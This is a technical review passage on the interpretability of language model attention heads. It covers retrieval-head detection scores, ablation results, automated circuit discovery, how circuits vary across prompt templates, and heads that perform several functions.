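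They also checked whether the ablation had damaged the models' general abilities. Accuracy stayed near normal on questions about which country a city is in, on popular trivia and on sums such as 47 + 23. The model has to read the numbers in a sum from the prompt, so the LOCOS heads are evidently not needed for every use of the input. But all these prompts are short, so the results can't rule out wider damage to how the model processes long texts.

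Ablating the heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so the heads aren't specific to non-literal questions.

### Is the result circular?

To rule out that removing LOCOS heads merely lowers the answer's logit, Gema and colleagues showed that ablating the 50 lowest-scoring heads did little damage. This control is weaker than it seems because many of those heads may suppress the answer, and removing such heads wouldn't be expected to hurt. Gema and colleagues describe the lowest-scoring heads as raising the logit mainly from text outside the needle, but a head can also get a negative score by lowering the logit from the needle. In the 3,000-token example, a head that contributed nothing from the needle would have to raise the logit by 249 from the other text to score −1, whereas a head that contributed nothing from the other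 text would only have to lower it by 1 from the needle.

Other results are stronger evidence against the objection. The attention-only version chooses heads without using the answer's unembedding direction, and ablating its top 50 still cut Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L by more than half. The LOCOS heads also mattered on tasks that were not used to choose them. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the same 50 LOCOS heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking an object as people carry it around.

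The advantage over copying heads did not transfer as reliably. Ablating LOCOS heads reduced performance the most in 6 of 12 comparisons across the six models and two benchmarks. Ablating copying heads reduced MuSiQue performance more in both Gemma models and OLMo, but slightly improved BABILong scores in three models. The best score for finding important heads therefore depends on the task and the model.

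### What a better list means for the dispute

Fifty fixed heads were thus necessary for Qwen3-8B to answer hundreds of new prompts, and nearly necessary on another benchmark. Disabling the same number of heads chosen by copying left 73% of the NoLiMa score intact. Someone who tested only the copying heads could have wrongly concluded that no small fixed set carries retrieval in this model, because the test used the wrong heads. The step-by-step experiments of Lin and colleagues are open to the same objection, since they compared active heads with static heads chosen by copying.

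The number of heads selected also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking some random sets of 16 heads did as much damage as masking the 16 that Ma and colleagues had detected. Masking their top 64 heads did more damage than masking any of ten random sets of 64.

However, a fixed set of heads can be necessary on every prompt even if no single head in it is necessary on all of them. If the 50 heads consisted of five groups of ten, each handling one kind of question, ablating all 50 would stop retrieval for every kind, even though 40 of them would be idle on any given prompt. The ablations are evidence that a short static list can work, but they don't show that the same heads are active on every prompt. LOCOS computes a value at every step before averaging, so the same method could test whether the heads that write the answer change as much as the heads that copy it.

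Individual heads on the list may also be dispensable. Gema and colleagues ran prompts with the needle removed or scrambled, then restored the activity of one head at a time from a run with the needle intact. Of the ten heads with the largest effects, only two were among the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the LOCOS heads as important collectively, without claiming that each one matters on its own.

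### Different heads for finding and writing

The scores may identify different heads partly because they detect different stages of retrieval. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Ye and colleagues place the QRHead heads in layers 17 to 20, while the highest LOCOS scores are in layers 29 to 34. Plausibly, the middle layers locate the passage and the later ones write the answer. LOCOS may exaggerate this difference because it favours heads close to the output. But the heads with the largest individual effects were also in the upper layers, so the writing heads probably do come late in the model.

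Models that process images show a similar split. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four models several pictures and a question about one of them. They ranked heads by whether each head attended most to the right picture, and separately by whether a small network trained on the head's output could identify that picture. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

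They then ablated up to 30 heads that were on both lists, only on the attention list or only on the output list. Removing heads on both lists had the most consistent effect on accuracy. Removing heads only on the output list had little more effect than removing random ones. A head's output can contain the right information without the model using it, so measuring that output isn't enough to identify retrieval heads either.

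### Heads that translate

Copying also fails as a test when the answer is in a different language from the document. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) hid English needles in English text and had models answer in other languages. If the needle recommends "a walk in Chaoyang Park" and the model writes "Spaziergang" in German, a head gets credit for attending to "walk", which a separate language model matches to the German word. The paper calls the highest-scoring heads "retrieval-transition heads".

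In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 transition heads for German were also among the top 15 copying heads. Of the top 50, 28 were on both lists. The transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, and many of the copying heads were in the last three.

Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads at a time on tasks where the question and answer were in the same language. On school maths problems in four languages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.7% with no heads masked, 52.0% with random heads masked, 38.9% with copying heads masked and 6.7% with transition heads masked. Even in English, masking the transition heads reduced the score from 73.2% to 3.6%.

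These heads are clearly important, but retrieval may not be the main reason. Patel and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong under both kinds of masking. In German, 64% of the failures with transition heads masked were incoherent text, compared with 13% with copying heads masked. In English, the figures were 31% and 10%. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing the ability to write coherently, so a larger drop doesn't by itself show that a score is better at detecting retrieval.

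The heads identified as copying heads also vary with language. Patel and colleagues found 183 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that passed a threshold of 0.01 in at least one of five languages, but only 84 of them passed in all five. That threshold is low, a tenth of the one used in the 2024 study of retrieval heads. Heads scoring near it could easily pass in one language and just miss in another, so this is weak evidence that different languages need different heads.

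### In-context and parametric heads

A detector can also look for heads that matter more when the model has a document than when it relies on memory. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, did this by tracing each answer back through the network and giving every head a share of the credit, $R_h$. They scored each head by

$$D_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\left[R_h(y_{\text{doc}})\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\left[R_h(y_{\text{mem}})\right]$$

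In the open-book condition, the document contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and $y_{\text{doc}}$ is the document's answer. For example, the document might contain the claim that the boxer Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter. The closed-book condition has no document, and $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the correct answer from memory. The 100 highest-scoring heads are in-context heads, and the 100 lowest-scoring are parametric heads.

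In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 in-context heads reduced the share of correct answers about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights. The in-context heads were chosen on questions with altered documents, but they also mattered on a separate set of trivia questions.

In-context heads that mainly process the question are most important in the middle layers, while those that retrieve the answer are most important in later ones. To test the retrieving heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced these heads to attend to it. Llama then produced the title with a recall of 93%, compared with 16% when they did the same to random heads. This suggests that the heads' OV circuits can copy whatever text the heads attend to, so their function could stay the same while the context changes what they attend to.

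The split between the two groups isn't clean, because removing in-context heads also reduced accuracy when there was no document. Kahardipraja and colleagues propose that some of these heads interpret the question, which the model needs to do with or without a document. To test this, they took the outputs of question-processing heads from a prompt with a question and inserted them while Llama processed a biography without one. Llama answered the missing question correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads.

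## Do different prompts for one task use different circuits?

Researchers have to compare circuits between prompts to find out whether each prompt uses only some of the heads on a fixed list. Several studies from 2026 did this and found that rewording a prompt can change its circuit a great deal. Another found that circuits with quite different connections can do the same job about equally well. None of them used questions about long documents, but some of their tasks also require the model to find its answer earlier in the prompt.

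### How automated circuit discovery works

Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge between two nodes means that the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Because every component can read from all the earlier ones, even GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in one common version of the graph.

The methods need pairs of prompts: a clean one, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which lacks the information that the behaviour depends on. ACDC, a widely used method from 2023, applies activation patching to one edge at a time, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. It then freezes the edge in that state if

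$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}}(\cdot\mid x,\tilde x)\big)<\tau$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $C$ is the set of edges that are still active, $e$ is the edge being tested, and the KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. ACDC works backwards from the output through the whole graph, and the edges it never freezes form the circuit. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

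Testing edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, and keeps the edges with the largest effects. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input, which takes more compute but is more accurate.

With either approach, researchers then test whether the circuit is sufficient by freezing everything outside it, and whether it is necessary by freezing only its edges.

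### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence comes from indirect-object identification. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". A person could solve this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and worked out by hand a circuit that performs it in GPT-2 small. In that circuit, name-mover heads attend from the last word to the remaining name and copy it, so the task is a simple case of in-context retrieval.

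The prompts come in two name orders. In the example above, the names, including the answer, appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary, which researchers call ABBA. If the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", the order is BABA. The corrupted version usually replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that no name occurs twice in the prompt.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the hand-made circuit on altered prompts, including some in which both names occur twice, so discarding the repeated name no longer works. The circuit still worked, reusing all its components and needing only some extra input edges. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), however, found that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. Both studies started from one circuit for the whole task, so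 neither could show whether individual prompts have their own circuits.

### One head with different inputs

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method looks for whatever made each head attend where it did. It splits the head's QK circuit into pairs of directions, so that the raw attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

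$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are a pair of directions and $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength. A signal is what one earlier component writes in one of these directions. The method removes signals from the calculation, most influential first, until the attention weight drops below a threshold, and records the ones it had to remove. It then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals. This takes a single run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

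The prompts covered both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, such as sentences that begin with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording instead.

The two name orders in GPT-2 small can use the same heads despite the split between them. Franco and colleagues measured overlap on edges together with the directions they use, so a head can appear in both groups with different inputs. One of the name-mover heads, in layer 9, does this. For the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching feature at "to", and the name mover attends from "to" to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt the answer is the first name, so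 this mark would pick out the wrong person, and the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description, so the details are tentative. The difference between the name orders is better supported, because it also appears when one compares the signals as vectors, without using the descriptions.

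This name mover would count as stable if circuits were compared by their heads, but as changing if they were compared by their edges or signals. Similarly, in mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts reused the same components, but some of the signals between them were specific to a language.

### Templates with almost nothing in common

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report a more extreme result in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them.

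From this and similar results, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task can be written using any number of templates. But their agreement templates may not all pose the same problem. In "The teachers the parent", the verb must agree with "parent", the last word, so the model can read the noun's number at the current position. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the verb must agree with "senators", so attention must bring the noun's number forward from the start of the sentence. If this difference separates the two groups, the low overlap reflects the model doing two different tasks more than doing the same task in two ways.

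Wu, Tonin and Cevher used these two prompts to test whether a circuit from one template works on another. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard similarity of 0.126, which means they shared about 164. The figures below are the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
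| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The reused circuit accounted for most of the model's behavior on the first prompt but made the model prefer the wrong verb on the second. The circuit clearly failed to transfer, though one pair of prompts isn't enough to tell how common such failures are.

Overlap was much higher on programming tasks. One of them is closer to retrieval, because the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Across a dozen small code models, circuits from different templates had an average similarity of 0.21 to 0.38, compared with about 0.03 expected for random circuits of the same size. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges. Some of these models had been trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which makes circuits smaller, but even they used different circuits for different templates.

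### Moving the evidence

The position of the evidence within a prompt can also change which heads matter. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested Pythia-410M on prompts with 200 symbols, each either B or C. They measured how strongly the model preferred the word "various" to "successful" at the end of the prompt, neither of which is a correct answer. They studied the count effect, which is the change in this preference when the prompt went from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs.

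The search selected heads separately for four arrangements of the symbols. It needed one head when all the Bs came first, three when the symbols alternated, and about seven when the order was random. When all the Cs came first, it reached its limit of 12 heads without meeting its target. Ablating the selected heads removed 66% to 92% of the count effect, compared with 2% to 7% for random heads from the same layers.

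Li, Khargonekar and Shen then tested whether heads chosen for one arrangement also work for another, using eight heads each time. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite counts and compared the resulting change in preference, $\Gamma$, with the count effect, $\Delta$:

$$\text{match}=1-\frac{|\Delta-\Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A match of 1 means that patching these heads reproduces the whole effect. Between arrangements, the match ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so some sets of heads worked well in another arrangement and others did worse than no patching. Changing the wording of the final cue lowered the match much less, to between 0.70 and 0.96.

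The low scores may overstate how much the mechanism changes. In the main experiment, the count effect was 0.24 logits when all the Bs came first and 3.18 in random order. Because the score divides by this effect, a patching error of the same size lowers the score about 13 times as much in the first arrangement. The task also involves weighing evidence rather than retrieving a particular fact.

Heads selected on symbols also contributed somewhat to accuracy on ordinary sentences. In another test, the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Its accuracy was 77.2% before ablation. Ablating eight heads chosen on yes/no questions about symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads chosen on such reports and 0.8 for random heads. Some of the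 transfer from symbols to sentences may come from heads that help produce "yes" or "no" rather than heads that compare the evidence.

### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test on copying. It kept the task and layout constant and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten filler words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. Induction circuits do this kind of copying.

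They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Words in different bands had the same distribution of lengths. For each of the five conditions and five Pythia models, they generated three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. They then tested each circuit on the other conditions as well as its own, with every edge outside it frozen:

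| Model | Similarity, same condition | Similarity, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Pythia-1.4B's circuits for copying rare words differ from its circuits for copying common words, but circuits from the same condition differ from one another almost as much. A circuit also loses only one to three points of accuracy when it is moved to another condition. Comparing circuits only between conditions could therefore make it seem that the model copies rare and common words with different circuits, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialisation.

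Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model often fails at the task even when intact. Edges present in all five conditions recovered much less of the performance, 67% in Pythia-160M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B.

The heads were more stable than the edges. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attended from the last position to the target word, as an induction head should, and all 25 were in the core shared by all five conditions. Edges that varied across conditions were more likely to involve heads that attended to the first token or spread their attention widely.

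A circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on how strictly it is tested. Many earlier studies kept all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method had rejected. Under this looser test, the accuracy of the fully shared core in Pythia-1.4B rose from about 12% to about 97%. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the increase as inflation, which is fair if the aim is to identify edges. But the increase is also relevant to a dispute about heads, because it shows that the components common to all five conditions can do nearly all of the copying if they keep all their outputs.

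### Is the copying circuit really interchangeable?

Circuits found on rare words work better on common words than the reverse, a difference that averages across conditions hide. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones. In the other models above 70 million parameters, the difference was five to nine points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since circuits for rare words have more edges and include most of those in the circuits for common words. That is plausible, but it also suggests that copying rare words depends on some extra edges. The circuits seem to share a mechanism, but they are not fully interchangeable.

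One of the paper's main transfer tests is harder to interpret than it appears. The test added "band-specific" edges, defined as edges found in only one condition, to the fully shared core, and they helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. However, the accuracy they added equals the entire gap between the shared core and the full circuit, while another analysis in the paper found that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the shared core, including many that other bands also use, so it would be unsurprising if they helped those bands too.

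In another test, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. The output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, whether or not the bands matched. The researchers made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which was the final layer in two of those models. At the final layer, the vector already holds the answer, so the result is weak evidence about how the model found it.

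The positive control is much stronger evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The same discovery method then gave circuits with a similarity of 0.79 within each mechanism and 0.21 between them, and the parts specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist, but two groups of heads that both copy could be harder to tell apart than heads and MLPs.

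The tests could also miss small differences. Depending on the model, they had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points. These disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation also left the larger models close to chance, so there was little left to measure. The circuits don't record token positions, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, the method would count it as shared.

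### Why many circuits can do the same job

Redundancy explains how circuits can differ and still work. Suppose that copying requires six particular edges plus one edge from each of four pairs, where either member of a pair will do. When ACDC tests one member of a pair, the result changes little because the other still works, so ACDC freezes the tested edge. The remaining member is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If a second run keeps the opposite member of every pair, the two circuits have ten edges each and share six of the 14 distinct edges between them. Their similarity is 0.43, the same as the figure for different conditions in Pythia-410M. A slight change in the prompts or in the order of testing could decide which edges survive.

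Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, confirmed that the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests the heads within each layer. When they changed only that order on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Some redundant heads are backups. Kevin Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that contribute little to the indirect-object answer until an experimenter ablates the main name movers, and then take over the copying. A method that freezes components as it searches can trigger the same response, and may include a backup in its circuit that matters little in ordinary use. Other redundant parts work at the same time. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2-7B in which several paths each wrote the answer using a different part of the context.

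Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. After finding one, they ran an optimiser that rewarded task performance and penalised edges already in use. This produced two subgraphs of GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name in every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a similarity of 4.1%. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every subgraph.

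They conclude that a model can contain several mechanisms for one task, all active in normal use. The claim that several mechanisms can exist is well supported if "mechanism" means a subgraph that can do the task alone. But it doesn't follow that all of them are active in normal use, because an optimiser that chooses freely among 32,500 edges could find a subgraph that can do the task but contributes little to the full model's answer.

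The ablations are also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing the first subgraph from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second subgraph's edges were still in place. If the second subgraph were a separate mechanism, accuracy should have stayed much higher. The 96 shared edges may therefore be far more important than one would expect from so few edges.

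Chen and colleagues looked for a small essential core and found three edges that form a single path, from the input through the first MLP and one head in layer 10 to the output. With everything else switched off, the model still predicted the right name 86.7% of the time. When they excluded these edges, they could no longer find a subgraph that scored above 80% on the mixed task. But when they searched separately on ABBA and BABA prompts, still excluding the edges, they again found small subgraphs that worked well. The core was needed for one circuit to handle both name orders, but not for either order alone. This fits the finding that GPT-2 small handles the two orders differently, and it shows how averaging over templates can make a component look more essential than it is.

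### Do the findings conflict?

The studies changed different things about their prompts, and only some of them tested whether a circuit from one kind of prompt works on another:

| Study | What varied | Task | Did circuits or heads transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Indirect object | Not tested |
| Wu, Tonin and Cevher | Sentence template | Subject-verb agreement | One pair of prompts: mostly in one direction, not in the other |
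| Li, Khargonekar and Shen | Order of the evidence | Weighing counts | Well between some orders, badly between others |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Copying | Yes, with some loss from common to rare words |

These results mostly don't conflict directly. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the rule or the position of any relevant item, so the same mechanism should work. But changing the name order or the template can remove a cue that the mechanism relies on, such as the mark for the second item in a pair.

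Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their test on subject-verb agreement, using a single template and varying only the frequency of the nouns. Circuits from different frequency bands had similarities of 0.54 to 0.84 and transferred almost completely between bands. Wu, Tonin and Cevher varied the template on the same task and found almost no overlap between the circuits of their two groups. The two studies used different models and discovery methods, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that templates affect circuits much more than word frequency does.

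Low overlap between the circuits for different templates does not show that they use separate mechanisms. In the copying study, circuits with a similarity of 0.37 can perform almost equally well, and so can optimised subgraphs with a similarity of only 0.04. High overlap does not guarantee the same computation either, because the layer 9 name mover appears in both groups of circuits but responds to different signals. Only a transfer test measures whether one circuit can replace the other.

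Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a small test of layout, in which they removed the ten filler words from the copying prompts and extracted new circuits from Pythia-160M. The similarity between the old and new circuits was 0.54, slightly lower than between circuits for different frequency bands. The circuit for prompts with filler scored 92.4% on those prompts and 88.9% on prompts without filler. The circuit for prompts without filler scored 82.7% on those prompts and 80.4% on prompts with filler. Both circuits could therefore still copy when the layout changed, but the change was mild because the target still comes straight after the words that identify it.

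### What would settle the question for retrieval

Research on retrieval from documents still lacks a test of whether the heads chosen for one layout also matter in another when the question and answer stay the same. A contract could state the notice period in a paragraph or in a table row, and the question could come before or after the document. Researchers would use the same scoring method to choose 50 heads for each layout, then ablate each set on both layouts.

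Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact. If disabling the paragraph heads cuts accuracy on tables to 5%, and disabling the table heads does the same for paragraphs, one set of heads serves both layouts. If disabling each set cuts accuracy to 5% on its own layout but leaves it at 80% on the other, retrieval depends on the layout. An intermediate result, such as 40% on the other layout, would suggest that the two layouts share some heads and that each also uses additional heads.

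The experiment would need sets of heads of equal size. In one comparison by Li, Khargonekar and Shen, heads transferred well in one direction and poorly in the other, but one set had 12 heads and the other had one. The experiment would also need several lists for each layout, drawn from different samples of prompts, because two lists for the same layout will differ somewhat. Because of backup heads, it should include the reverse test, in which the experimenters let only the chosen heads read the document and freeze the rest.

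Existing work tests this only in part. Ablating the heads that Gema and colleagues chose on one benchmark badly reduced Qwen3-8B's performance on two others with different formats. This is evidence of transfer in one direction, but they did not choose heads on the other two benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much more damage ablating heads chosen on those benchmarks would do. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies retrieval heads separately for each style of prompt. Ablating one style's heads on another style's prompts would test this directly.

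## Does a head keep one job in every context?

A head that matters for both paragraphs and tables may still do different things in each. Ablation can't reveal the difference, because it removes everything the head does at once. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, using a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. They found that one head does three unrelated jobs, but were unsure whether another does one job or many.

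The tool relies on features, which are directions in the residual stream that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word ending in a particular sound. A separate network, trained on the model's activity, finds these directions. Write $d_a$ for the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ for how strongly it is active at position $i$, so that $x_i \approx \sum_a f_a(i)\,d_a$. The raw attention score then splits into pairs of features:

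$$q_i\cdot k_j\;\approx\;\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position, contributes to the head's attention to the earlier position. The tool splits the head's output in a similar way.

### Matching by sound

Some induction heads match more than repeated tokens. In the model Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match something more abstract. One head matches rhymes as well as repeated words. When one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before.

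The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head's QK circuit matches sounds. Its OV circuit works as it does in literal induction, reading the line break and raising the logit of another. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match translations, antonyms, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

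The usual induction score counts only attention to the token after an exact repeat, so it misses rhyming matches. By that score, a head that copies from both exact repeats and rhymes would appear active on a repeated passage and idle on a poem, although it copies from a match in both.

### Years, split words and line breaks

Earlier research at Anthropic had described an early-layer head that helps Haiku track the length of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head attend between the pieces of years and long words. For example, Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

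A head can treat different tokens alike if its weight matrices map them to similar vectors. To check for this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the strongest output, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. This is good evidence that the head does three jobs, but not proof, since clusters can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. A stronger test, which nobody has done yet, would replace the head with three new ones that each do one job and check that together they reproduce the original.

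Even in its job with years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986 when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had suggested this limit.

### Is "answer selection" one job?

Another head was known from multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. But none of the texts that activate it most strongly are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it also works in a dialogue between two speakers and in a sentiment classification task. In each case, the head attends to and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. They think the head helps the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the text is about to mention.

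The features involved in this head differ completely between contexts, even though principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud with no clusters. For example, the feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question is never active at the same time as the feature that marks the relevant sentiment.

To test whether the head treats these features alike, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The nearest ones mark other kinds of relevant content, even though they are almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. As a simple example of how this can happen, the vectors (1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0.2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.04, but a matrix that keeps just the third number makes them identical. If that number means "relevant", the head can respond to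 relevance without distinguishing the kinds. In the same test on the line-width head, however, the nearest neighbours of a feature for years were all about years.

Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has one job, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "copies relevant content" is too vague to check against every text. A more precise description would also predict when the head is inactive.

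If they are right, this head is close to being a retrieval component that works the same way in every context. However, something earlier in the model has to mark the relevant content, and that part could still vary. If different heads are found to matter for contracts and for tables, the reason might be that the model marks the answer differently in each but then copies it in the same way.

### Looking for the odd one out

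Luger and colleagues only partly understand the fourth head, which attends mostly between places, people and teams. They noticed that it seemed to attend more to items that don't belong. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

They then generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The head's weights explain why. A country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream. After the query and key matrices are applied, that similarity falls to −0.47, while for foreign cities it is about zero. The head therefore suppresses attention to the cities associated with the country.

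On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, which mentions the Zambian charity Chikumbuso, the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the charity's name and written Zambian features at "a", so the odd-one-out head was responding to Zambia rather than to the word itself. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27. These results only partly support this explanation, because most of those countries fit a Zambian passage no better than Ivory Coast does, yet the head put far less weight on "a" for them.

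### Narrow tests and broad averages

A researcher who studied these heads only on multiple-choice questions or wrapped lines of text would have described only a fraction of what each one does. The needle test is also narrow, since it can show that a head copies a hidden sentence but not what else the head does. Masking 100 retrieval heads disables their other functions too, so some of the damage to reasoning in the 2024 experiments on Mistral may have come from losing those functions.

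Many heads seem to have several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 small and estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. That estimate may be too high, because features that look unrelated can share a pattern that a reader misses, as almost happened with the answer-selection head. But the researchers confirmed, without using features, that one head in layer 10 both copies digits and helps predict the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

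Heads in larger models also seem to mix attention patterns. Using passages from four novels, Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve categories, such as attention to the previous token or to the token after an earlier match. With attention sinks excluded, the median head's largest category accounted for only 23% of its attention, and just one head came close to using a single category. But these categories describe where a head attends, and a head with one job could use several of them. For example, the answer-selection head would attend to the previous token whenever the relevant content was there.

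Oskin's results on 13 "reader" heads bear more directly on retrieval. These heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word in a way that helps predict the next word, and Oskin identifies them with the retrieval heads described in 2024. They respond strongly to repeated phrases. One head gave a token 21 times its usual attention at that distance when the token followed a one-word match, and 176 times when it followed a two-word match.

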